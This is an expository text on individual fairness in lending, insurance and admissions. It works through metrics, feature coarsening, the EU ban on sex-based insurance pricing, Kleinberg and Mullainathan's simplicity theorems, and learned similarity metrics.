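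Suppose a tax authority compares people who all earn $50,000, and the only other thing it records about them is their height. Anyone who rejects the height tax wants these people at distance 0 and their tax bills equal. This is the zero metric, adopted for a good reason. Height carries some information about earning ability, which the authority must then ignore. People sometimes ignore predictive information deliberately, as when an insurer charges everyone the same premium despite knowing that their risks differ. The lender's repayment record is also predictive, but ignoring it would deny Dee the benefit of having repaid her loan, whereas the short taxpayer has done nothing to earn a discount.

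## Choosing how finely to distinguish people

Most lenders compare applicants by features that distinguish some of them but not others. If no two predictions can differ by more than 1, individual fairness under the discrete metric requires only that applicants with the same values for those features receive the same prediction, whichever features the lender uses.

### Counting the permitted predictors

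A lender who can only approve or refuse has one free choice for each cell, so with k cells IF permits 2ᵏ predictors.

| Features compared | Cells | Permitted yes-or-no predictors |
|---|---|---|
| None | all six together | 2 |
| Earlier loan | Ana, Ben, Dee; Cem, Eli, Fay | 4 |
| Earlier loan, income | Ana, Ben; Dee; Cem, Eli, Fay | 8 |
| Earlier loan, income, group | Ana, Ben; Dee; Cem; Eli, Fay | 16 |
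| Application number | each applicant alone | 64 |

Adding a feature can split cells but never merges them, because applicants who differed in an earlier feature still differ in it. IF therefore still permits every predictor it permitted before. With the earlier loan alone, the lender can approve everybody, nobody, only those who repaid or only those who did not. Adding income permits four more predictors, all of which treat Dee differently from Ana and Ben. One of them refuses Dee and approves the other five. Before the lender added income, Dee could have complained that Ana had the same record and got a loan. She can no longer make that complaint, whatever the lender's reason for adding income.

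Adding a feature does not always split a cell. If the lender compares applicants by earlier loan and group, the cells are already the four in the table's fourth row, because applicants who match on both also have the same income. Removing income from the longer list would therefore leave all 16 predictors permitted, even though it might look like a concession to poorer applicants.

The number of permitted predictors also doesn't show whom a feature space protects. Income alone and the earlier loan alone each permit four predictors, but they share only the constant ones. With the earlier loan, Dee must get the same decision as Ana and Ben, but with income she must get the same decision as three people who failed to repay.

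Five yes-or-no features can produce 32 cells, and if all 32 are occupied, there are more than four billion possible yes-or-no predictors. Empty cells don't add to the number of predictors, so with six applicants there are at most 64.

(With other metrics, adding a feature can make IF stricter. Suppose the distance between two people is the share of features on which they differ. Ben and Dee differ in income but not in their records, so they are 1/2 apart. If the lender adds country of residence and both live in the same country, the distance falls to 1/3, and chances of approval that differ by 0.4 no longer pass.)

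### One premium or two

In insurance, the choice of cells determines whether low-risk drivers must subsidize high-risk ones. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 drivers and expects annual claims of 400 each from 900 of them and 1,400 each from the other 100. Total expected claims are 900 × 400 + 100 × 1,400 = 500,000, so a single premium must be 500 to cover them. Let D be 0 for equal premiums and 1 for unequal ones, so that the cell rule applies. IF permits only a single premium when no feature separates the two kinds of driver, but it also permits premiums of 400 and 1,400 when some feature does.

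| | Drivers | Separate premium | Pooled premium | Effect of pooling on each driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 900 | 400 | 500 | pays 100 more |
| High risk | 100 | 1,400 | 500 | pays 900 less |

Pooling moves 90,000 a year from the low-risk drivers to the high-risk drivers. Whether this is fair depends partly on why the 100 are expensive to insure, for example whether they drive recklessly or live on a street with many accidents. Once a feature separates the drivers, IF permits either arrangement, and it would even permit the insurer to charge the 900 more than the 100.

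The pooled premium of 500 assumes that everybody stays. If low-risk drivers leave, the remaining claims fall on fewer people:

| Low-risk drivers who stay | Break-even premium |
|---|---|
| 900 | 500 |
| 600 | about 543 |
| 300 | 650 |
| 0 | 1,400 |

Suppose 300 of the low-risk drivers would pay at most 480 for cover, another 300 at most 530 and the last 300 at most 600. At a premium of 500, the first group leaves. The premium then rises to about 543, so the second group leaves, and then to 650, so the third group leaves too. Pooling has then helped nobody, because the high-risk drivers pay 1,400, the same as under separate premiums, and 900 people who would have paid the 400 that their cover costs have no insurance. A small change in the numbers can prevent this. If the second group would pay 560 instead of 530, the premium stays at 543, and the high-risk drivers still save more than 850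 each.

Economists call this adverse selection, and they disagree about how often it happens. *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?* (Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler, 2014) reviews both sides. Some economists expect premiums to rise considerably when enough of a pool is high-risk. Others think the threat is exaggerated, or that low-risk people are just as likely to be the keener buyers, perhaps because cautious people both drive carefully and like to be insured. Compulsory insurance can also stop people from leaving the pool. In Germany, for example, car owners must have liability insurance, so a driver who finds the pooled premium too high can avoid it only by giving up the car.

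Drivers can still change insurers when insurance is compulsory. If a rival can identify the 900 low-risk drivers and offers them a premium of 450, they each save 50 by switching, the rival earns 50 on each, and the first insurer is left with the 100 high-risk drivers. Oxera's *Risk based pricing* (2018), an article from an economics consultancy, describes this incentive and adds that pricing has become more precise as data have become cheaper to collect and analyse. An insurer may therefore be unable to ignore a predictive feature unless its competitors must ignore it too.

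### A feature that the law removed

The European Union imposed such a rule for sex. Under a 2004 directive, using sex to calculate premiums and benefits could not change what individuals paid or received under new contracts. But the directive let member states keep proportionate differences where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk (European Commission, 2011). The consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged a Belgian law based on this exception. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that an exception with no time limit was incompatible with equal treatment of men and women (*Judgment of the Court*, 2011), and the exception lapsed on 21 December 2012.

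The Test-Achats ruling puts every man in the same cell as the women who share all his other recorded features. This coarsening applies to all insurers at once, so none can undercut the others by using sex to set premiums.

The size of the change depended on how much insurers had relied on sex before. Aseervatham and colleagues estimated that reliance from the 2011 liability premiums of about 38,000 policyholders at one German car insurer. Men aged 21 to 25 paid about €129 a year more than women who were otherwise alike. Premiums differed little between ages 26 and 65, and from 71 to 75 women paid about €37 more than men. Merging the cells for men and women should therefore lower premiums for young men and old women and raise them for young women and old men.

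Early price reports for young women are consistent with this. Before the ban, Oxera forecast that motor premiums for women aged 20 would rise by 11 per cent or more, according to the trade magazine Life Insurance International. A month after the ban took effect, Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22% after gender-based pricing* (2013) reported that premiums for British women aged 17 to 19 had risen by £231, or 22.1 per cent. That rise was twice the forecast minimum, but a comparison over a few weeks cannot separate the effect of the ban from other price changes.

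Pooling alone would have lowered premiums for some people. Yet Schanze's *Injustice by Generalization* cites a German newspaper's January 2013 report headlined "More expensive for all". In the example of the 1,000 drivers, high-risk drivers pay less under any pooled premium below 1,400, so if everyone really paid more, something else must have raised costs or margins. Aseervatham and colleagues mention possible causes that Oxera found in Belgium and the Netherlands, including the expense of repricing and insurers' uncertainty about who would buy at the new prices.

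Immediately after the ban, men's and women's car insurance premiums in Britain still differed by £27 on average, according to Ledger Insights' *The impact of tech on insurance discrimination*. A gap can remain because men and women differ in other features that insurers still use. In the German data, the cars of men aged 21 to 25 averaged 78 kilowatts of engine power, while those of women the same age averaged 59. Powerful engines may cost more to insure in their own right. But when an insurer stops using sex and re-estimates its prices, engine power can become a proxy for sex, and the surcharge for it can include some of what the insurer used to charge for being a young man.

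Aseervatham and colleagues compare two ways of removing sex from insurance pricing. The usual way is to delete the variable and re-estimate prices. The other, which Pope and Sydnor proposed in 2011, is to estimate prices with sex included, so that the weight on engine power reflects only its own effect, and then charge everybody the average of the male and female prices. The two methods gave almost the same premiums for middle-aged drivers but different premiums for the young and the old, especially young women. In artificial data with a correlation of 0.6 between the banned feature and a permitted one, deletion preserved about 30 per cent of the price gap that averaging would have removed.

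IF cannot distinguish between these methods because both charge a man and a woman the same if their other features match, which is all the cell rule requires once sex is removed. The methods differ in how much more they charge the driver of a powerful car than the driver of a weak one, but the rule does not limit that difference because the two drivers are in different cells. The Commission's guidelines also give insurers some choice, because they allow factors correlated with sex as long as they are true risk factors in their own right.

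To remove the influence of sex by averaging, the insurer must know each customer's sex, which is still a practical problem. Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, notes that the standard academic remedy for proxies assumes that insurers have the protected attribute when they train their models. It adds that this is a particular difficulty in the UK, where insurers have been unable to price motor and household insurance by sex since 2012. An insurer that sets prices with a coarser feature space may therefore need a finer one to check them.

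The ban also changed who bought insurance. Huang and Salm (2018), in *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection*, studied Germany, where about 10 per cent of people have private health insurance and most others belong to a public system whose premiums depend on income. Private insurers had charged women more because women on average have higher health costs. After the ban, the annual rate at which women switched from public to private insurance rose by 0.4 percentage points relative to men's. Men's rate had been 0.6 points higher, so the ban removed two thirds of the difference. Among the self-employed, who pay the full premium in either system, the effect was 3.7 points and the difference disappeared.

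Huang and Salm rule out some other explanations. The switching rates of men and women had followed similar trends before the ban, and the result was almost the same when they left out parents of children under three, whose benefits changed at about the same time. They found no significant effect on moves back to public insurance, which the law restricts, and their data on premiums were too imprecise to show much. The change brought private insurers customers with higher expected costs, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. It helped the public system, because private insurers had been drawing away a disproportionate number of people who cost little to cover.

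### When simpler predictors do harm

Pooling benefits the people whom a finer description would put at a disadvantage. However, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove a result in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that counts against preferring coarse features out of concern for a disadvantaged group.

In their model, a decision-maker ranks applicants and admits a fixed share of them from the top. Each applicant has a list of features and belongs to either an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. An applicant's true merit, such as future performance, is a function f of the features alone, so two people with the same features have the same merit whatever their group. A simple predictor divides applicants into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average merit. At least one cell must contain people of different merit, because otherwise the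 predictor would not simplify anything.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a ranking by its efficiency, which is the average merit of those admitted, and its equity, which is the share of those admitted who come from the disadvantaged group. They prove two theorems:

- For every simple predictor there is another ranking that is at least as efficient and at least as equitable at every admission rate, and strictly better in both respects at some rate.
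- If a predictor ignores group membership and lumps together people of different merit, then telling it each person's group makes it more efficient and less equitable.

They illustrate the idea with a college that stops reading admission essays. The following numbers fit one of their worked examples. Of 1,000 applicants, only those with both good grades and a strong essay have high merit. The others have almost 0 merit, which counts as 0 in the calculations below.

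| Grades | Essay | Merit | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | strong | 1 | 360 | 10 |
| good | weak | almost 0 | 90 | 40 |
| poor | strong | almost 0 | 40 | 90 |
| poor | weak | 0 | 10 | 360 |

Suppose the college has 370 places. If it looks only at grades, it must choose at random among the 500 applicants with good grades, 50 of whom are disadvantaged. It can do better by first admitting the ten disadvantaged applicants with good grades and strong essays, then filling the other 360 places at random from the remaining 490 applicants with good grades. The table compares the expected results of four rules.

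| Rule | Disadvantaged applicants admitted | High-merit applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 37 | 273.8 |
| Ten strong disadvantaged applicants first, then grades | 39.4 | 274.5 |
| Grades and group | 0 | 296 |
| Grades and essays | 10 | 370 |

The rule that admits the ten first does better than grades alone on both measures, as the theorem on simple predictors implies, but only very slightly here. The rule that uses grades and group illustrates the harm described by the other theorem. Among applicants with good grades, 80 per cent of the advantaged have high merit but only 20 per cent of the disadvantaged do, so a college that cares only about merit now gives every place to the advantaged group. If the college also read the essays, it would have no such reason to consider group membership, because grades and essays together determine merit.

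In the last row, reading everybody's essay is by far the most efficient rule, but it admits only 10 disadvantaged applicants, compared with 37 under grades alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem guarantees that some more complex rule is both more efficient and more equitable, but, as they acknowledge in their own example, that rule need not be the one that uses all the features. A lender therefore cannot cite the theorem to show that adding a column will help group b.

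The better rule may also violate IF. Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both have good grades and strong essays. When the ten go first, the disadvantaged applicant is certain of a place, while the advantaged one has a chance of 360 in 490, or about 73 per cent. If the college compares people by grades and essays, these two are at distance 0, so the rule violates IF. It satisfies IF only if group membership is one of the features compared. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend this use of group membership as a remedy for the harm that simplification does, and point out that in many settings the groups reflect geographic or educational disadvantage, which decision-makers may lawfully consider.

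The theorems also need a strong form of disadvantage. At every step up in merit, the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged applicants must rise. In the college example, from the bottom row of the applicant table to the top, it goes from about 0.03 to 0.44, 2.25 and 36. A lower average in one group is not enough. In a counterexample in the same paper, the advantaged group has the higher average merit, 0.182 against 0.174, but among people who share the value of one important feature the disadvantaged group does better, whichever value it is. Telling a coarse predictor each person's group then helps the disadvantaged group as well as efficiency. (The remaining technical assumption excludes coincidences in which two different sets of people have exactly the same average merit.)

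The six loan applicants do not meet the condition either. If Ana, Ben, Dee and Fay would repay a new loan, both groups would repay at the same rate. But among applicants who failed to repay the earlier loan, nobody in group a would repay the new one, while one of the two in group b would. A lender who knew only how applicants had handled the earlier loan would therefore predict better after learning their group, and would raise Fay's score.

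A field experiment by Agan and Starr, cited by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, provides some evidence that the mechanism matters outside the model. It studied "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. After the laws took effect, racial disparities in callbacks grew significantly. One of the main interpretations is that employers relied more on race when they could no longer see the record. Test-Achats differs from these laws because it removed the group feature itself, so insurers may turn to features correlated with group membership.

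### Finer or coarser

A finer feature space lets people show what distinguishes them from others who otherwise look similar. Dee benefits when the lender considers her record as well as her income, and a disadvantaged applicant with an excellent essay would benefit from having it considered. Better information can also make a group feature unnecessary. After the EU ban, according to Ledger Insights, a British insurer called "Drive Like a Girl" began covering both sexes if they installed a device that monitored their driving. A careful young man can now get a careful driver's price, which he could not when insurers judged him by his sex. The European Commission (2012) had named driving behaviour as one of the factors that would have to replace sex in car insurance.

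But the same monitoring could record every journey, and then no two drivers would share a description. Under the discrete metric, individual fairness would permit any prices. For it to protect careful drivers, the descriptions have to be coarser, such as a few bands based on how often drivers brake hard. Individual fairness would then require the same premium for all drivers in a band.

Broad cells also make predictions more reliable. If 3 of 4 past borrowers in a cell repaid, the estimated repayment rate is 75 per cent, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points. With 300 of 400, the estimate is the same but the standard error is about 2 points. Splitting people into very small cells can therefore produce differences in treatment that reflect little more than chance. Kleinberg and Mullainathan recognise this reason for simplicity, along with the expense of collecting data and the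 wish for models that people can understand. They present lost equity as another disadvantage to weigh against these benefits. *Trade-offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, which adopts their framework, acknowledges that simplifying a classifier may increase fairness in some cases.

Schmeiser, Störmer and Wagner (2014) surveyed people in five European countries. Aseervatham and colleagues report that respondents generally accepted different premiums for different risks but were least willing to accept differences based on sex or age.

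Costs can also be spread without coarse features, through transfers between risk pools, which Aseervatham and colleagues mention as an alternative to banning features. The insurer of the 1,000 drivers could charge 400 and 1,400 while the state collected 100 from each low-risk driver and paid 900 to each high-risk driver. Everybody would end up paying 500, as in the pool, and no rival could attract the low-risk drivers by sparing them the 100. The high-risk drivers' protection would then depend on the state, because IF would permit the insurer's separate premiums with or without the transfer.

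## Choosing the distance between people

The discrete metric measures only whether two descriptions differ. A graded metric also measures by how much, so someone has to decide how much each recorded difference counts. If the lender compares Ana and Dee by earlier loan and income, only their incomes differ, so averaging the differences, as in the example of Ben and Dee, puts them 0.5 apart. Approval chances of 0.9 and 0.6 then satisfy the fairness condition, because they differ by only 0.3.

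With eight more features on which Ana and Dee have the same values, the limit falls to 0.1, and the same two predictions violate it. Income now matters less, though nobody decided that it should, because each feature added to an average reduces the weight of all the others.

Summing the differences instead of averaging them has the opposite effect. Suppose the earlier loan and income keep a weight of 0.5 each and the application number is added with a weight of 1. Ana and Dee are then 1.5 apart, and because total variation never exceeds 1, their chances can differ by any amount. The same is true of Ana and Ben, who are 1 apart even though their files match in everything but the application number. A longer list of features can therefore tighten IF's limits or remove them, depending on how the metric combines the features.

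### Weights and units

Both rules are weighted sums:

d(p, q) = w₁|p₁ − q₁| + w₂|p₂ − q₂| + … + wₖ|pₖ − qₖ|,

where p₁ is person p's value for the first feature and w₁ is that feature's weight. Averaging sets every weight to 1/k. A weight is the largest gap in predictions that one unit of difference in the feature can justify by itself. A weight of 0 removes the feature from the comparison, so choosing features is a special case of choosing weights.

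The units matter as much as the weights. Suppose the lender records exact incomes and divides each difference by the range of incomes on file. If that range is 100,000, two applicants whose incomes are 50,000 apart differ by 0.5. If somebody with an income of a million then applies, the range grows about tenfold and the same two people differ by only about 0.05, which tightens the limit on how much predictions may differ for them and everybody else already on file. Zhao and Ng avoid this by rescaling features with statistics from the training data, which stay fixed when new people apply.

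Overlapping features are another trap. A lender who records salary, income tax and pension contributions has counted income three times. Researchers often use the Mahalanobis distance, which can handle such overlaps:

d(p, q) = √((p − q)ᵀK(p − q)).

Here p and q are lists of feature values and K is a table of weights. The entries on its diagonal weigh single features, and the others let differences in two features reinforce or offset each other. For example, if income and debt are both on a scale from 0 to 1, and K has ¼ on the diagonal and −¼ elsewhere, the distance is half the gap between the income difference and the debt difference. Someone whose income and debt are both higher than Dee's by the same amount on these scales is at distance 0 from her.

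Someone also has to choose the overall scale of the distances. Doubling every distance leaves the order of similarity unchanged but doubles every limit. With total variation, very different people must be close to 1 apart for the condition to work as intended, so the metric has to be calibrated to that range. Dwork and colleagues regard this as a weakness of total variation.

### The metric that a model already satisfies

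Few people could write down weights for ten features from scratch. Yeom and Fredrikson (2020) suggest in *Individual Fairness Revisited* that judging a metric may be easier than constructing one, so they take a finished model and look for a metric under which it is individually fair.

Their first theorem shows that there always is one. Let M be any model, and define the distance between two people as the distance between their predictions:

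d_M(p, q) = D(M(p), M(q)).

Let d_M(p, q) = D(M(p), M(q)) be the distance between the predictions M makes for p and q. Because D is a metric on predictions, d_M has the properties that IF requires of a similarity metric. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two people is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. M always satisfies IF under d_M, because the condition becomes D(M(p), M(q)) ≤ D(M(p), M(q)). M violates IF under any metric that puts even one pair of people closer together than their predictions are.

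Every model satisfies IF under some metric, so reporting that a model does is uninformative. For the lender who approves everyone in group a and refuses everyone in group b, the theorem's metric depends only on group membership.

For a complicated model, d_M is as complicated as the model, so Yeom and Fredrikson restrict the search to weighted metrics. These include the weighted sum above and variants that raise the differences to a power, add them, and take the root. Linear regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results. By their second theorem, the smallest of these metrics that a linear regression satisfies is the plain weighted sum in which each feature's weight is the absolute value of its coefficient.

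Suppose the lender's model is

score = 0.3 + 0.4 × repaid + 0.2 × high income − 0.1 × group b,

where each feature is 1 if it applies and 0 if not. Ana and Ben score 0.9, Dee 0.6, Cem 0.3, and Eli and Fay 0.2. The implied weights are 0.4 for the earlier loan, 0.2 for income and 0.1 for the group.

| Pair | Features that differ | Implied distance | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, Eli | earlier loan | 0.4 | 0.4 |
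| Ana, Dee | income, group | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cem, Eli | group | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cem, Dee | earlier loan, group | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Cem and Dee are closer in score than the metric requires because Dee's repaid loan raises her score while her group lowers it. The weights still could not be smaller, because a low-income applicant from group a who had repaid would score 0.7, which is 0.5 above Eli, and those two differ in the same features as Cem and Dee.

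An auditor can ask the lender to defend the weights as claims about lending. In this model, a low income counts half as much as an unpaid loan, and belonging to group b counts half as much as a low income. She may accept the first claim and reject the second. If she sets the group's weight to 0, the distance between Cem and Eli becomes 0, and the model violates individual fairness because their scores differ by 0.1.

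She should multiply each weight by a realistic difference before comparing it with the others. Even a coefficient as small as 0.000004 per euro allows a gap of 0.2 between people whose incomes differ by 50,000 euros. If a hiring model satisfies a metric that gives race a weight of 0, Yeom and Fredrikson conclude only that the model does not use race *directly*. A large weight on the applicant's postcode could have much the same effect as using race directly.

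For neural networks, Yeom and Fredrikson alter the model to fit a chosen metric. Their method, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of a person's description, runs the network on each copy and uses the share of each answer as the prediction. Similar people's noisy copies fall in almost the same region, so their predictions are close. Yeom and Fredrikson took the metric's weights from a logistic regression on the same data. In a test that detected epileptic seizures from brain recordings, the original network was right 96.6 per cent of the time and the regression 82.2 per cent. With Gaussian noise, the smoothed network came within about 0.2 points of the original under two of the three kinds of metric they tried. On the other three datasets, the original network was within 1.5 per cent of the regression's accuracy, so there was little advantage to preserve. However, a metric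 taken from a regression contains whatever the regression learned, including any weight on group membership, and enforcing the metric through smoothing does not justify it.

### Who sets the metric

Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator would typically impose the metric or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They did not want to leave the choice to the lender. They conceded that the metric would most likely be only "society's current best approximation to the truth". They also noted that colleges, advertisers and lenders already use metrics, often without stating them, and argued for making these public.

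In lending, the obvious way to measure the distance between two applicants is to compare their credit scores. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, warn that these scores may encode past discrimination. People would then have to supply a more careful metric, but 10,000 applicants make almost 50 million pairs, and no committee could assess them all. Kim and colleagues propose that a panel of experts judge the distance for a small random sample of pairs instead.

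A sample cannot guarantee fairness for every pair, but it can support a weaker requirement that covers a large collection of sets of pairs. One such set might contain every pair of a repaying applicant from group a and a repaying applicant from group b. Within each set, the average gap in predictions may exceed the average distance only by a small tolerance. The number of sampled pairs needed grows with the logarithm of the number of sets and does not depend on how complicated the experts' metric is. The sets must be large enough to appear in the sample, but they should also be specific. If the only set consists of all pairs across the two groups, and group a has better credit on average, the lender could treat even the unqualified members of group a better than the qualified members of group b.

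When the pairs in a set are close together on average, the weaker requirement still protects most of them, although an applicant cannot tell whether she is in a protected pair. For example, if predictions range from −1 to 1 and the average distance and the tolerance are both 0.01, the predictions for at least 90 per cent of pairs differ by no more than the pair's distance plus 0.2.

### Asking people which cases are alike

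Experts find it hard to say whether Ana and Dee are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, but they can often say more easily whether Dee is more like Ana or Eli. In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) learn a Mahalanobis distance from such comparisons. An earlier method by Christina Ilvento also needed some numerical distances and assumed that experts made no mistakes in their comparisons.

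Olson and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming that an expert picks the closer person with a probability that depends on the difference between the two squared distances. If Dee's squared distance is 1 from Ana and 2 from Eli, the expert picks Ana with probability e²/(e¹ + e²), or about 73 per cent. The algorithm first makes a rough estimate of K from all the answers, then adjusts it step by step to make the observed answers more probable. Under assumptions about how the features vary, Olson and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate shrinks towards zero as the number of people and the number of steps grow. The proof concerns recovering the experts' metric, and it holds even if the experts are prejudiced.

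Oddly, the distances in this model also grow as the experts answer more consistently. A unanimous panel would therefore put people far apart and permit large gaps in treatment, even though nobody asked the panel how large a gap would be acceptable.

In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) uses one set of judgements to determine which people are similar and another to determine how far apart their scores may be. With a tolerance of 0.2, the scores of any pair within distance 1 may differ by up to 0.2, and pairs farther apart have no direct limit. The usual condition makes the limit proportional to distance, so with the same constant, a pair at distance 0.5 could differ by only 0.1. Shah points out that this proportionality is an extra assumption, which a judgement about the acceptable gap does not support by itself. Shah also treats the choice of features as part of the standard, because the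 same weights have a different meaning when applied to different features.

With separate answers, we can calculate how much predictions must change when the standard changes. Ana's and Dee's predictions, 0.9 and 0.6, are 0.3 apart. If the limit on that difference drops to 0.1, the smallest correction changes each by 0.1, to 0.8 and 0.7. If the limit rises again, neither has to change.

Leaving the standard undecided can require larger changes to people's scores than choosing one would. In one of Shah's examples, four people score 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One proposed standard limits the gap to 1/6 for the first two people and for the last two, while a rival proposal sets the same limit for the middle two. Meeting either proposal alone requires moving someone's score by 1/12. Meeting both, because nobody yet knows which will apply, requires moving someone's score by 1/4. With n people, the required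 change can be up to n − 1 times as large as under the more demanding proposal alone.

People can also help decide which features belong in the metric. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) sets out an experiment on American recidivism scores, which predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Crowdworkers judge whether it is fair for two defendants to have very different scores when a similarity function rates them as highly similar. Each worker sees only the features that one function uses. If the function that includes race does significantly worse on these judgements than one without any disputed features, race should be left out. The experiment can test a claim about public opinion, but whether public opinion should decide the matter is a separate question, especially if the defendants belong to a minority and most of the crowdworkers do not.

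### How close counts as similar

Many methods compare people only with others inside some radius, and the choice of radius can change whether their treatment is judged fair. Zhao and Ng compare each person's prediction with the average prediction of the neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. This identifies individuals who are treated differently from their neighbours, whereas the usual condition identifies only pairs. They also train models to keep these differences small. On the Adult census data, an earlier method called SenSeI left 19.4 per cent of people with predictions more than 0.005 away from their neighbourhood average, and its balanced accuracy was 71.0 per cent. One version of Zhao and Ng's method left 18.1 per cent, with a balanced accuracy of 73.7 per cent. Penalising differences between pairs gave similar results, at 18.0 and 73.5 per cent.

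An average can conceal large differences. If Dee has a 0.5 chance of approval and her two neighbours have chances of 0 and 1, her chance equals their average but differs from each of theirs by 0.5. Zhao and Ng therefore also report the direct differences between neighbours. With the strongest fairness penalty, these differences fell by 25 per cent on Adult and 68 per cent on COMPAS, a set of recidivism records.

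Someone with no neighbours inside the radius also has a deviation of 0, and so passes for the same reason as an applicant with a unique description under the discrete metric. This affected 1.5 per cent of people on Adult, but 25 to 27 per cent of those tested in a set of 481 heart attack patients. A wider radius gives more people neighbours, but the neighbours are less alike. When Zhao and Ng widened it on Adult from the 5th to the 25th percentile of the distances between people, the share without neighbours fell from 2.9 to 0.4 per cent and the average deviation rose from 0.15 to 0.22. An auditor who sees only the average deviation might conclude that the model with the wider radius was less fair, when much of the rise may come from comparing people who are less alike.

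A similar confusion arises when each model has its own tolerance, or permitted gap. In *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, Ding, Zang and colleagues (2026) studied models that make several predictions from intensive care records, such as the risk of death and the length of stay. Audits of such models often derive the tolerance from distances inside the model's own representation of the patients. On one hospital database, these tolerances ranged from 0.275 to 0.416 across four methods, so a gap of 0.35 would have counted against one method but not another. On a second database, Ding and colleagues gave all seven methods the same tolerance, and the method that had ranked last for fairness came first.

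Their audit puts predictions for different tasks on a common scale and compares them, for example one patient's risk of death with another's length of stay. This makes it poor evidence about whether similar patients are treated alike. The objection to movable tolerances does not depend on how the audit compares predictions. Yeom and Fredrikson's first theorem describes the extreme case, in which the model determines the whole metric and cannot fail. Ding and colleagues recommend using reference data to set one tolerance for each dataset and applying it to every model.

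### Features that nobody has listed

In the methods described so far, a person chooses the features, even if an algorithm chooses the weights. With a learned representation, an algorithm also chooses the features. It turns each person into a list of numbers, and the distance between two people is the distance between their lists.

In a simple case from their experiments, Zhao and Ng find the directions in which the average features of the sensitive groups lie and delete them before measuring distances. Among the six applicants, group a has more people who repaid and more people with high incomes, so the deleted direction is a mixture of the two features. After the standard rescaling, one number per applicant remains. Dee is at one end, the three people who failed to repay are at the other, and Ana and Ben are exactly halfway between. Repaying a loan on a low income now counts for more than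 repaying one on a high income. One could defend this, since Dee had less to repay with, but it follows from the group averages of six people rather than from anyone's choice.

Other methods start from a few human judgements and use a model to supply the rest. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a network in which only some pairs carry a similarity rating. A model learns a representation that keeps those pairs close, predicts which other pairs are similar, adds them and repeats. It also adds some pairs at random so that the ratings spread to parts of the network that had none. On a network of academic authors, the measure of unequal treatment fell from 32,624 to 8,021 with the original ratings alone and to 2,780 after the expansion. The F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.88 and then to 0.78. Salganik and colleagues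 simulated the ratings from the recorded features instead of collecting them from experts, so the experiment shows that the method can extend a known formula but leaves open whether it can extend human judgement.

A language model can convert a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a direction. Texts with similar content usually have embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely those directions match, with 1 meaning they are the same. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to match each of 1,273 medical exam questions with its nearest neighbour, then asked a language model to answer both together and treat similar cases similarly. Accuracy rose from 68 to 84 per cent. The closest pair, with a similarity of 0.96, described women aged 43 and 48 who developed liver damage after an appendectomy,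 and both questions had the same correct answer.

The result is little evidence about fairness to people. The items are exam questions with known answers. The new prompt also included an instruction to pick out the decisive clinical features, and that instruction alone could have raised accuracy without any comparison. Wang and colleagues also did not check whether the embedding is unaffected by details a doctor should ignore.

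A lender could embed applicants' letters in the same way. Dee's letter might mention that she is on parental leave until next month, and the embedding could reflect this although nobody had made parental leave a feature. It could also reflect her name, her spelling and the length of her sentences. Few letters are identical, so almost every applicant has a unique description, and IF constrains the lender only if the distances are small. If the distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, two applicants' chances of a loan may differ by up to 0.04 when their letters have a similarity of 0.96, and by up to 0.17 when the similarity is 0.83.

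The auditor can't read weights off such a metric, because the numbers in an embedding aren't labeled with features, but she can measure distances. She might change the name at the foot of Dee's letter, embed the letter again and measure how far it has moved, then restore the name and do the same after deleting the sentence about parental leave. If changing the name moves the letter farther, the metric allows the lender a larger difference in treatment for a name than for a temporary loss of income.

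## Defining similarity by the outcome to be predicted

A lender could avoid arguing about how to weight applicants' features by defining similarity by the outcome it wants to predict. Two applicants would count as similar if they were equally likely to repay, whatever else their files contained. Räz proposes a condition of this kind, which he calls absolute individual fairness, because it is unclear what the correct metric on people would be.

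### Equal chances, equal predictions

Let Y be the true outcome, which is 1 if an applicant would repay a new loan and 0 if not. Let P(Y | p) be the probability distribution of that outcome given person p's description. For every two people p and q, absolute individual fairness requires that

if P(Y | p) = P(Y | q), then M(p) = M(q).

In the terms of Räz's preprint, people with the same probability of defaulting on a credit must get the same predicted probability of defaulting. He shows that this is a special case of IF. Put two people at distance 0 if their outcome distributions are the same and at distance 1 otherwise, and compare predictions by the discrete metric too. The only way to violate the inequality is then to give different predictions to a pair at distance 0. (Total variation rules out the same predictors.)

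Absolute individual fairness can require the same treatment for applicants whose recorded features differ. Suppose again that Ana, Ben, Dee and Fay would repay and that Cem and Eli would not. The lender describes applicants by earlier loan and income, and uses the repayment rate among people with the same description as each person's chance of repaying. The rate is 1 for Ana and Ben, who share a description, 1 for Dee, and 1/3 for Cem, Eli and Fay, who share another. Under the discrete metric on descriptions, the lender may refuse Dee and approve Ana and Ben, because her lower income gives her a different description. Absolute individual fairness forbids this because she is as likely to repay as they are, and a feature can justify different treatment only if it changes somebody's chance of repaying.

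### The coarsest summary that still predicts

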